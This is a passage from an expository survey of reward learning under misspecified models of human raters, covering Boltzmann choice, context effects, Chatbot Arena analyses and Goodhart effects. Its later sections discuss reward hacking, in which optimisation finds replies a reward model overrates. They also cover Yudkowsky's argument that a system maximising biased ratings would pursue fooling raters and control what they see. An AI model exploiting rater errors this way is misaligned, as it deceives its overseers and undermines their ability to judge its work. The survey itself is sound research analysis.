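Comparing replies in pairs avoids this error in ordinary reward-model training, but not in every method. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, treats a language model's probability of writing a reply as that reply's score. If 60% of people prefer one kind of reply to another, each reply of the popular kind should be 1.5 times as likely as each reply of the other kind. But if there are 10 possible replies of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the popular kind makes up only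 15/115, or 13%, of what the model writes. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long replies, since there are more ways to phrase them.

### When other options change the appeal of one

Psychologists and marketing researchers have described several context effects, in which an option's appeal depends on the other options available. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three. In the similarity effect, an option loses appeal when a similar one is present. In the attraction or decoy effect, an option gains appeal when a clearly worse one is present. In the compromise effect, an intermediate option gains appeal when extreme ones are present.

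The shares in the table are invented. When raters see only a short reply and a detailed one, they choose each equally often. A third reply is then added. The last column shows what a system would predict for the original pair if it fitted the Boltzmann rule to choices among all three replies.

| Effect | Added reply | Short | Detailed | Added | Predicted share for short in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
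| Similarity | Paraphrase of the detailed reply | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |
| Attraction | The short reply with a factual error | 60% | 38% | 2% | 61% |
| Compromise | A very long reply | 35% | 50% | 15% | 41% |

The correct prediction is 50% in every row. Which reply appears better depends on the menus the developer used, and more data from the same menus would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

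The attraction effect is the hardest to reconcile with the usual theory. The short reply's share rises from 50% to 60% when another option is added. A random utility model with fixed values can't produce this rise, whatever its noise, because adding an option can't move an existing one into first place. The red-bus pattern does fit a random utility model if the noise in the two buses' utilities is correlated.

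The similarity and attraction effects also work in opposite directions. People choose an option less often when a near-copy of equal quality is added, but more often when the added option is a visibly worse version, called a decoy. A correction that only accounts for similar options splitting choices between them would therefore make the estimates worse when a decoy is present.

Much of the classic evidence is about consumer products, and it is less certain how large these effects are for chatbot replies. Tripathi and colleagues say that one risk of ranking several replies at once is that people's judgments can depend on which replies are in the set.

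### Stopping at the first good option

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people often set a standard, go through the options in order, and take the first one that meets it, rather than looking for the best option. He called this satisficing.

If a rater's standard is 55, answers A (70) and B (60) are good enough and C (40) isn't, so the rater always picks whichever of A and B comes first. When the order is random, the rater picks each half the time, and the Boltzmann rule gives them equal scores. If B always appears first, the same rule gives B a far higher score than A.

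A system that correctly modeled the rater as satisficing would draw narrower conclusions. If the order is C, B, A and the rater picks B, then C fell short of the standard and B met it, but the choice gives no information about A. A rater who never noticed A could make the same choice, but this rater stopped because B was good enough. Swapping A and B would reveal the satisficing, since a rater looking for the best answer would choose the same one in both orders, apart from noise.

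Jeon and colleagues justified the Boltzmann rule with a "good enough" chooser that still picks A more often than B. Simon's chooser, by contrast, is indifferent among all options above the standard.

### Eliminating options one feature at a time

In Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects, a person picks a feature, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. A commuter who first picks door-to-door travel is left with the car. One who first picks a low fare is left with both buses and chooses between them by colour. If the two features are equally important, the commuter takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

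In Tversky's theory, only features that differ can decide between two options. For example, an old version of a chatbot might have features with a total weight of 10, and a rival might have different features with the same total weight. A new version keeps all the old one's features and adds one with a weight of 1. The old version then beats the rival half the time, and the new version beats the rival 11 times in 21, or 52%. From these results, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the new version beats the old one 52% of the time. Tversky's theory predicts that the new version wins every time, because the old version has no feature that the new one lacks.

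A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule would also infer the wrong reason for a reply's loss. If a rater drops every reply over 300 words, a 310-word reply loses however accurate it is. Under the Boltzmann rule, enough extra accuracy could always make up for the length, so the system might add detail, which can't help.

### When the menu is a good reason to change

Amartya Sen argued that a person's choice may reasonably depend on which other options are available. In one of his examples, a guest who would like an apple takes one if two are left in the bowl, but politely declines if only one is left. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home instead if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because they learn something about the acquaintance from the extra offer.

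A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule would treat the guest's choices as contradictory. It would infer from one bowl that the guest prefers an apple to nothing, and from the other the opposite. If both choices were equally common in its data, it might infer that the guest is indifferent. In the cocaine example, offering cocaine would sharply lower the odds of the guest choosing tea over going home, even though the guest never chose the cocaine.

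Neither person seems to be making a mistake. The first cares about leaving an apple for others as well as eating one, so taking one of two apples and taking the last apple are different options. For the second, the options are the same but their expected values have changed, because the menu is evidence about what tea at this house would be like. Raters may reason like the second person. A rater who sees that one of a chatbot's three replies cites a fake source has a reason to trust the other two less.

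Redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent, which limits its value as an explanation. If "the short reply beside a flawed copy of it" counts as a separate option, the attraction effect is consistent too, and no choice could violate IIA. A developer therefore needs a reason to treat one feature of the menu as part of what the person values and another as a distraction. One possible test is to show people how their choices changed with the menu and ask which choice they stand by. The guest would probably still refuse the last apple, but someone who chose a reply because of a decoy might not want to defend the change.

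The distinction affects what a system should do as well as what it should predict. An assistant that fetches fruit for the guest should leave the last apple. If an assistant placed a decoy beside its preferred reply, people would choose that reply more often but would be no better served.

### Votes between similar chatbots

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide a large test of what happens when some options are near-copies of others. Visitors see two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a leaderboard. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024.

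With only two answers on the screen, the votes can't test IIA directly. They can test whether one score per model is enough to predict every pair. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier for decisiveness:

log-odds of i over j = k · (s(i) − s(j))

Here s is a model's score, and k is set to 1 for pairs of unrelated models. If k is above 1, the votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. The estimates of k were 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At a k of 1.37, a predicted 55% becomes 57%, and a predicted 70% becomes 76%.

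In one of the larger comparisons, Meta's Llama 3 70B model beat the 8B model in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties. Their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

#### Correlated noise

Bakshi and colleagues explain this with a version of the Thurstone model in which the noise in two answers can be correlated. If ρ is the correlation and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then

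P(i over j) = Φ( (s(i) − s(j)) / (σ · √(2(1 − ρ))) )

Noise that two answers share cancels in the comparison, so a higher ρ leaves less noise to obscure the gap. In the running example, the rater picks A over B 68% of the time with independent noise and 74% with a correlation of 0.47. A k of 1.37 implies this correlation if unrelated models have no correlation, and a higher one if they have a positive correlation.

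How similarly two models write also predicts how decisive the votes between them are. In votes from 2025, similar wording accounted for nearly all of the difference between related and unrelated models, but in the 2024 data it did not. The three multipliers for the 2025 votes were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with much wider margins of error.

The size of the effect for versions depends on how ties are treated. Related models tie more often: 43% to 44% of votes between versions or sizes are ties, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. When Bakshi and colleagues included every tie in their statistical model, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the others barely changed. The result for versions is also based on only 17 pairs of models.

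Correcting for related models moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models had an average error of at least 2.5 points, however many votes there were.

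#### Menus of three

Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges to test IIA itself, which required menus of three. Eight models answered 200 Arena questions, and four judges chose among two or three answers at a time. The researchers measured the odds of the judges choosing an outside model over a given model, first when the third option was an unrelated model and then when it was a close relative of the given model. Replacing the unrelated model with the relative raised the log-odds by 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. This is about a seventh of the full red-bus effect, which would be ln 2, or 0.69, if all three models were equally good and the relative took votes only from the given model.

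Most of this shift may come from pooling different questions. Related models tend to do well on the same questions. If two equally good related models are much better than the outsider on half the questions and much worse on the rest, the outsider gets half of the pooled choices and each related model gets a quarter, even if every choice fits IIA. Within individual questions, the average shift was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

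There is little human data on larger menus. In PRISM, where people rated up to four chatbot answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear red-bus shift for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

This leaves the consequences for reward models uncertain. A reward model scores one answer to one question, so it may avoid errors that come from pooling questions. But its training data often pair two answers from the same chatbot, which are similar to each other. Bakshi and colleagues looked for extra decisiveness in such pairs in an older dataset of human judgements of summaries. They found a k of 1.17 overall but only 1.02 in the training portion, and considered the test inconclusive.

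### Differences that raters miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, multiplies the gap in value by a number specific to each pair as well, but takes this number to measure attention:

log-odds of i over j = default + attention · (v(i) − v(j))

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two answers may read equally well even though one contains a subtle error. If most raters miss it, the votes split evenly, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that the answers are about equally good.

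Unequal attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters pick the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. For one set of parameters, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their total win shares, as in a Borda count. B's total is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and A's is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so training ranks B first.

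More votes of the same kind don't solve this, because votes depend only on the product of attention and value. Even if a developer knew how much attention each pair received, the number of votes needed would grow with one over the square of that attention, so a pair that got a tenth of the attention would need about a hundred times as many votes.

#### Telling the two explanations apart

If near-copies are hard to tell apart, low attention should make the votes between them less decisive. Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite and consider this evidence against the attention model.

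The conflict is less direct than it seems, because Xing's model doesn't require attention to be low for near-copies. When two answers have almost the same layout and wording, any remaining difference may be easier to spot. Ties could also hide the effect of low attention, because visitors who notice no difference can declare a tie, which leaves more of the decisive votes to those who did notice one.

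Xing analysed 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models and found more cyclic disagreement than chance would produce if each model had a single score (p = 0.008). This doesn't settle the question either, because correlated noise, unequal attention and the pooling of different visitors or questions could all contribute to the cycles. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

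Researchers can't distinguish between the explanations using the votes alone, because either can account for whatever multiplier fits the data. They would have to measure or change attention separately, for example by highlighting the passages in which two answers differ. Highlighting should make the votes more lopsided if visitors had been missing the differences, but should change little if they were already focusing on them.

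Response times could also help. Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times carried some of that information, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. On Arena, researchers could compare the times for related and unrelated pairs with the same score gap. A slow vote would still be ambiguous, because a difficult question also takes longer.

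Separate ratings test for correlated noise more directly, because such noise should make a person's ratings of related answers rise and fall together. In PRISM, after allowing for each model's average rating, the correlation was 0.50 between two versions of the same model and 0.14 between unrelated models. This supports the correlated-noise explanation, but it involves only two pairs of versions, and the correlation could reflect particular people's tastes rather than noise in a single judgement. Having the same people judge the same pairs repeatedly would help to distinguish taste from noise.

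### Models that allow for the menu

The nested logit, an older model from economics, handles near-copies by putting similar options into groups, or nests. The Boltzmann rule applies within each nest, and a similar rule decides between nests. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how different the options within a nest are. For two buses in one nest and an equally attractive car,

P(bus) = 2^λ / (1 + 2^λ)

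When λ is 1, the nested logit is the ordinary Boltzmann rule and the car gets a third. As λ approaches 0, the car's share approaches a half. The same parameter makes choices between the two buses 1/λ times as decisive, which links the red-bus effect to the Arena result. A decisiveness of 1.37 implies a λ of 0.73, which would give the car 38%. Even if closely related chatbots took the place of the buses, the third option's share would be much closer to the Boltzmann prediction of 33% than to Debreu's 50%.

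The connection worked poorly in the test with language-model judges. For three of the four judges, the ordinary Boltzmann rule predicted choices from menus of three better than values of λ estimated from pairs did.

Pitis gives an example in which nests would matter more. A chatbot has eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. If it picks among them by the Boltzmann rule, it gives one of the paraphrases 91% of the time. If the paraphrases were grouped in a single nest with λ near 0, it would do so about half the time. Pitis describes using nested logits in RLHF as an open direction.

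#### What the data must contain

A developer has to choose the nests in advance or learn them from choices, and pairwise choices aren't enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that they can't identify the correlations in a Thurstone model, and uses choices of the best of three instead. Three options, for example, have two gaps in value and three spreads, one for the difference between each pair. One of these five numbers only sets the unit, which leaves four unknowns, but the three pairs give only three choice probabilities. Choices from a menu of all three options give two more.

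Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the models beforehand by their names and the wording of their answers, which left only a few multipliers to estimate. On held-out votes, the ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the correction roughly halved this error. When they set the correction using older votes and applied it to newer models, the results were too imprecise to show whether it improved the predicted odds.

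Pitis suggests checking, in any application, whether the odds between two fixed options change as other options are added or removed. A large violation, such as a fall in the car's share from 50% to 33%, would usually stand out with 100 choices from each menu. Detecting an effect as small as the one among the language-model judges takes far more data. If the three options are about equally popular, a shift of 0.10 in the log-odds reaches twice its standard error only with roughly 4,800 independent choices from each menu.

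#### Letting every option affect every other

Attraction and compromise effects need a more flexible model, because the nested logit doesn't allow a new option to increase another's share. The most general approach keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets the value of an option depend on the whole menu. Zhang and colleagues split this value into parts:

value of an option in a menu = its own value + effects of each other option + effects of pairs of other options + …

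A decoy makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles, while a near-copy makes them less likely to. In the compromise effect, two extreme options together make people more likely to choose the one between them. With 20 options, there are 380 effects of one option on another. If every combination of options can have its own effect, there are more than ten million terms, too many to estimate separately from any realistic dataset.

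DeepHalo, a neural network, reduces the problem by predicting the effects from features of the options, such as price or length. Each layer averages information about the whole menu and uses the average to adjust the value of every option. One layer captures the effects of single options, a second adds those of pairs, and so on. A developer can therefore limit the complexity by choosing the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepHalo predicted choices at least as well as leading alternatives on synthetic and real data.

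Even with better predictions, a developer still has to decide which part of an option's value a system should serve. Adding the same amount to the value of every option in a menu leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone don't fully determine how much of an option's value is its own worth and how much comes from the other options. Even if that division were reliable, the last apple and the decoy would both appear as effects of the menu on an option's appeal. Dropping all such effects would ignore the guest's manners, while keeping them all would treat the decoy's influence as something the rater wants.

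## How errors in the model of the rater carry over to what a system learns

A menu effect and a preference can produce the same choices, so a system that assumes the wrong rule for how people pick may also infer the wrong values. No simple rule describes exactly how people choose, so in practice it matters how wrong the rule can be before the inferred values become misleading. This depends on the kind of error and on how hard the system then searches for high scores.

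### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a system that assumes nothing about how people choose. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a value, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and carelessness. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

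1. A system observes only behaviour, which depends on both the planner and the reward function.
2. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the system can predict every action.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.
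6. A system therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't learn from observation.

In the three-answer example, the rater has values of 70, 60 and 40 and a beta of 0.076. Values of −70, −60 and −40 with a beta of −0.076 predict the same choices, but they describe a rater who likes C best and usually picks the answer they like least. The choices would also fit a rater who values all three answers equally but, out of habit, picks each one as often as the first rater does.

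Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so it barely lengthens the program. The explanation from habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and any explanation that fits must already be able to generate that behaviour.

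The fifth premise is a conjecture, supported by how detailed human biases are. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of a shopper's behavior has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the order of questions can change how a person judges their own values.

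If people were rational apart from random noise, we could avoid the problem by assuming so, but a bias produces a pattern that noise can't explain. Suppose a rater sees another user's score for answer B before scoring it. The rater's scores average 50 when the displayed score is 20, and 70 when it is 100. With 25 ratings in each case and a standard deviation of 15, the difference is more than four standard errors. The rater may have a fixed opinion of B that the displayed score distorts, or may value an answer more when other people like it. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well and are about equally simple.

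Even a small difference in length can matter, but which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. Under the usual way of favouring simple explanations, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the ordinary explanation starts out about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. No observation can change that ratio. A developer who picks a language because it gives the sensible answer has already made an assumption about people.

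The ambiguity would be harmless if the system only had to predict behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that either would serve equally well. The ambiguity matters when a system acts for the rater, because it would deliver A under the ordinary values and C under the reversed ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, suppose either A is worth 1 and B −1, or the reverse. Choosing either answer risks losing 2 points compared with the better one, while tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases.

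Yet people infer what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Common methods make such assumptions too. For instance, requiring beta to be positive excludes the rater who prefers C but usually picks A. The argument therefore shows only that the results of preference inference depend on assumptions the data can't check, not that such inference is hopeless.

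### How much damage a small error can do

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine models of people that are nearly right. They measure a model's error by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every choice the correct probability. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a squared error in the inferred values that is more than half the largest possible.

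In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that someone with a strong preference for low numbers is a billion times as likely as the rule predicts to pick a number in one very narrow range. Suppose this range is around 0.9 and a trillionth wide. Such a person picks a number in it only about once in 1,500 attempts, and the divergence is about 0.013. But the system infers a strong preference for high numbers if its only observation falls in that range.

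Such a case requires a quirk at exactly the points where the system has data, which is unlikely unless someone arranges it. Hong and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. It applies if the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the hidden parameters change, both for the model and for the person. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

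where the average covers the situations that the person encounters.

Comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model meet this condition if the score gaps stay within a fixed range. Suppose A's true lead over B is 10 points, but the rater overrates A by 8 points and so picks A 80% of the time instead of 68%. A system that doesn't know this overestimates the gap by 8 points. The divergence is 0.033. A Bradley-Terry score gap is the gap in value multiplied by beta, so with a beta of 0.076, A's true lead is a score gap of 0.76. If true score gaps lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.064. The theorem then limits the error in the score gap to about 1.02, or about 13 points, which is larger than A's true lead. Because the limit applies to the squared error, a developer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the permitted error.

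For some biases, the limit is too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit for people who care less about the future than the system assumes. It depends on the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, if the system assumes a factor of 0.99 and the true one is 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 500.

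Hong and colleagues found smaller errors in their experiments than the theory allows. In one test, they trained a program to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers moved the system's model of the players from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Human preferences over chatbot replies have many more unknowns, so a wrong model has more ways to fit the data with a wrong answer.

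### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked which errors still let a system with unlimited data identify exactly the same best behaviour, and which also leave the ranking of all other behaviours unchanged.

The Boltzmann rule correctly identifies the best behaviour for any person who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. But to preserve the whole ranking, the rule must be correct apart from the value of beta. For example, suppose the rater picks A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. The system correctly infers that A is best, but it puts A only 0.11 above B, and B 2.2 above C. With the true values, delivering A 80% of the time and C 20% is worth 64 on average, which is better than always delivering B, worth 60. With the inferred values, always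 delivering B looks better. A wrong beta can't cause this reversal, because it multiplies all the gaps by the same number.

A model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no error under either standard. None of the three common models that Skalse and Abate examined, including the Boltzmann rule, tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can have 8 points now or 10 points two steps later. The later reward has a present value of 8.1, so the person slightly prefers to wait. A system that assumes a factor of 0.99, and is told that the immediate reward is worth 8, infers that the later one is worth about 8.3. If it then plans with the person's real discount factor, it calculates a present value of 6.7 for the later reward and takes the immediate one.

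Skalse and Abate's test requires the best behaviour to be exactly right, so a model can fail it while doing almost no harm. They expected small errors in the discount factor to have small effects, but left the question open. In a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measured the size of the resulting errors and concluded that very mild misspecification can make them very large.

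Hong and colleagues' positive results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative ones because they apply to a more restricted problem. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single set of values if the model were correct, and that choice probabilities change smoothly with those values. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and note that their negative results may not hold when the possible reward functions are limited. For example, if only one event has any value, the discount factor may not affect which behaviour is best. A developer can therefore expect a better model of people to give better values when there are few unknowns, but can't rely on this for a flexible reward model.

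### Overestimating beta

With unlimited data, a wrong beta doesn't affect the ranking, but a system often has to act after only a few answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that overestimating beta is then usually worse than underestimating it, because the system treats mistakes as strong evidence. They prove that if the rater passes over a better option, the probability of that choice under the true values is at most

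exp( −beta · value lost by the mistake )

With a beta of 0.076, the model makes a 10-point mistake 47% as likely as the best choice, compared with 5% for a beta of 0.3. A system that assumes 0.3 will therefore treat a single mistake as strong evidence against the rater's true preferences.

The loss from a wrong beta depends on what else the system could do. Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is worth 70 and the other 60, with equal initial chances of either being the better one. The system can also deliver a safe answer that is certain to be worth 69. With the correct beta of 0.076, the expected value of the answer the rater chooses in a single comparison is 66.8, so the system delivers the safe one. With a beta of 0.3, the system calculates an expected value of 69.5 and delivers the chosen answer. But the rater picks the better answer only 68% of the time, so the chosen answer is worth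 66.8 on average, 2.2 points less than the safe one. With a beta of 0.02, the system delivers the safe answer even after the rater picks A five times in a row, and loses one point if A is worth 70.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grids. They estimated beta from 20 answers in which the simulated person pursued a known goal, then inferred an unknown goal from five more answers. When people's answers were very noisy, using the estimated beta gave much better results than using a default of 1. It also helped when people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, although neither group follows the Boltzmann rule. Estimating beta made no difference for people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

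The researchers also ran a small study with seven people. Estimating beta improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which they had made difficult with slippery controls, but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the system chose which kind of question to ask. Underestimating beta is also harmful in that setting, because a system that underestimates how reliable comparisons are may ask for demonstrations instead.

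A developer who estimates beta this way has to give people a goal and assume that they pursue it as they would their own. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a fairly mild one. It would be less convincing for chatbot raters, who can follow instructions about which answer to prefer but may read more or less carefully when the answers matter to them.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

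A perfectly rational rater can be harder to learn from than a noisy one. If a rater always picks the better answer, a system can learn that A is better than B but not by how much. If a Boltzmann rater picks A 68% of the time, the system can also work out how much better A is, provided it knows beta. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some cases Boltzmann behaviour reveals everything about a person's values while rational behaviour reveals nothing.

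They found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane, and the system tries to infer which of four sets of values the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same whatever their values. One who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges. The system's average log loss, which measures its remaining uncertainty, was 1.383 after it watched the long-sighted driver. Guessing among four equally likely possibilities gives 1.386, so the system had learned almost nothing. After it watched the short-sighted driver, the loss was 0.690, about the same as guessing between two equally likely possibilities.

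These gains require a good model of the irrationality. When Chan and colleagues assumed the Boltzmann rule with a fixed beta of 10, some biased behaviour misled the system so badly that it would have done better to ignore the data. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Ghosal and colleagues got better results from the Boltzmann rule with some of the same biases, probably because they fitted beta to the person, and a lower beta makes a system less confident in what it infers from behaviour that doesn't fit its model. All of Chan and colleagues' people were simulated, so the results show how much a correct model of bias would help but not how easily a developer could find one.

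### What searching for high scores adds

Even errors that average zero lead to worse choices when a system searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 options then has an average score of about 3.5 but an average true value of about 1.8, because value and error vary equally and so each accounts for half of a high score on average. The search is still worthwhile, since a random option has an average value of 0, but choosing by true value would yield an average of about 2.5.

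The outcome is very different if large errors are more common. The table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) rescaled to have the same standard deviation.

| Number of options | Value of the top scorer, normal errors | Value of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
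| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

When rating errors have heavy tails, searching through more options eventually makes the result worse. A score of 20 is almost certainly due to a large error, because true values that high almost never occur. As the number of options grows, the expected true value of the top scorer falls toward that of an option picked at random.

RLHF developers usually restrain this search by penalising the chatbot for its KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this works when errors have light tails, because loosening the penalty then lets the true value keep rising. With heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its replies are no better than the original model's.

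The penalty fails in such cases because changing a small fraction of replies adds little divergence but can greatly raise the average score. Suppose the original model produces replies that score a million with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the new model produces them once in 1,000 replies, its average score rises by 1,000, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.03. With the normal errors in the table, a score of a million would be so improbable that the same change would add about 250 million to the divergence, and the penalty would prevent it.

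Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about those models, but future reward models could have heavier tails. That could happen even if the errors in individual ratings are Gaussian, because a reward model also makes its own errors on replies unlike those in its training data.

A system can behave badly even when its reward model has a low average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees good behaviour, but how low it must be depends on the training data. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic sets of training data for which the system behaves badly. Suppose a reward model overrates one reply in 1,000 by 10 points and is otherwise perfect. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but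 a search through 5,000 replies has a 99% chance of finding an overrated one. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when developers penalise changes from the original model.

### Whether biased ratings are fatal or merely costly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes a stronger claim in *List of Lethalities*. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learns the ratings perfectly will therefore give high scores to whatever fools the raters. Yudkowsky concludes that if a powerful system maximises these scores perfectly, the result will kill the raters.

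The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* begins with one participant questioning why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, since it should lose some value in the places where it is wrong. The other replies that an approximation is safe only if it is accurate everywhere, and that human ratings are extremely inaccurate in many situations.

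Simple arithmetic supports the claim about approximation. If a reward model is within 5 points of the true value for every possible reply, the reply it scores highest is at most 10 points worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. This limit doesn't hold if the model is accurate only on familiar replies. The dispute is therefore about how large the errors become in the unfamiliar situations that a powerful system could reach.

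The dialogue gives everyday examples of large errors in people's judgements. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of someone's memory of it, so a park designed to maximise remembered enjoyment could keep its visitors waiting most of the day. The participants recognise that this result is disappointing but not deadly. An argument for a fatal outcome must also assume that the system can control what raters see and that training gives it a reason to.

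The participants disagree about what training would produce. The sceptic argues that replies which look good usually are good, so training also rewards real quality, and that very many examples might define a concept such as happiness well enough. The other participant expects a system to form a reasonable concept of happiness from its training data but to pursue high ratings instead of happiness. Rater bias alone doesn't establish this prediction, which is about how training shapes a system's goals.

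Another reply to Yudkowsky's claim is that neural networks can learn from very poor labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 random labels for every correct one. It still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. This is not very surprising, because random labels spread evenly over the ten digits. Each image gets about ten labels for each wrong digit and eleven for the right one, so the right digit remains the most common label.

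The result therefore doesn't rebut a claim about predictable errors. If each correct label came with two wrong ones that were always the same digit, the network would learn the wrong digit. The reply is stronger when raters' biases differ. If some people overrate confident answers and others underrate them by as much, their pooled errors will behave like noise. Only the biases that most raters share will remain, and nobody has measured how large these are for the kinds of behaviour Yudkowsky has in mind.

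Collecting new ratings as a chatbot changes also provides only partial protection. If the reward model overrates a strange new kind of reply, new ratings will correct it when raters can see that the reply is bad, but will confirm the error when the reply fools them too. The dialogue describes how such errors could build up during training, as raters penalise the misleading replies they catch and reward the ones they miss. The evidence so far fits the view that biased ratings are harmful. Experiments on current reward models can't settle whether they could be fatal, because that depends on how far future systems can move into situations that people can't judge.

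### Training that allows for wrong labels

A developer can try to correct rating errors by estimating which labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that the rater first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that a later event, such as a distraction, may reverse the label. If the rater first chooses a label with probability p, and labels are reversed with probability ε, that label is recorded with probability ε + (1 − 2ε) · p, as in Wu's experiment with reversed labels.

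Earlier methods used one value of ε for all the data. Flipping-aware DPO estimates a separate value for each pair of replies from their lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how strongly the chatbot already favours one of them. It alternates between improving these estimates and training the chatbot.

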